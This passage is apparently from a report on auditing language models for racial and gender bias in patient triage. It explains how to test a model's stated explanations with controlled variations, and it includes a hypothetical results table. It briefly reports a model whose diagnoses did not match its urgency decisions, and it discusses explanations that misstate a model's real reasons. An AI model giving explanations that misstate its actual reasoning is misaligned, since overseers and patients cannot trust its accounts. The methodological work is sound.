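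An explanation also gives an ethics committee a reason it can accept or reject. If the model writes that Reed should go first because she has had poor access to care, the committee can decide whether poor access should count. If it should, the hospital can record each patient's actual access instead of letting the model guess it from race. Lane can also challenge any fact the explanation states about her, which she can't do if the model gives only a score.

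### Turning an explanation into an experiment

Explanations are most useful to a researcher as suggestions about what to test. In Wong's headache test, the models' severity ratings were mostly 7 to 9 out of 10 for everyone, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the gap between young men and women, but the diagnoses gave a clue to it. Such a clue still needs to be tested against the models' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 86.7% of 38-year-old women the diagnosis associated with less urgent care, yet sent all of them to the emergency room.

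Suppose a model favours Black patients over clinically equal white patients and explains that they may be poorer. The researcher can state both patients' finances and see whether the preference shrinks. One version should add an irrelevant shared detail as a placebo. Another should make the white patient poorer, to check that the model responds to income at all. With each pair in both orders, the results might look like this:

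| What the files add | Black patient chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Both patients were born in March | 65% |
| Both have the same income, savings and insurance | 55% |
| The white patient is much poorer | 35% |

Here, stating equal finances removes 10 of the 15 points above an even split, and the last row confirms that the model favours poorer patients, so assumed poverty is a good explanation for most of the preference. If the third row had stayed at 65% while the last fell to 35%, the model would have been using income when it was stated, but its explanation for the racial gap would have been wrong.

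The remaining 5 points may not be a response to race alone. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the same problem with human respondents, who make assumptions about a country's location when they read that it is a democracy. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating a background fact evens out beliefs about that fact and closely related ones, but not about everything else. Even when both patients have the same income, the model may assume that the Black patient has had worse care in the past. The researcher can state that both patients have had the same care and run the test again.

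A researcher can ask the model for the smallest edit to the file that would reverse its decision, then make the edit and see whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming such edits. Asking them to base the edit on a written rationale made the edits resemble human reasoning more closely but change the decision less often.
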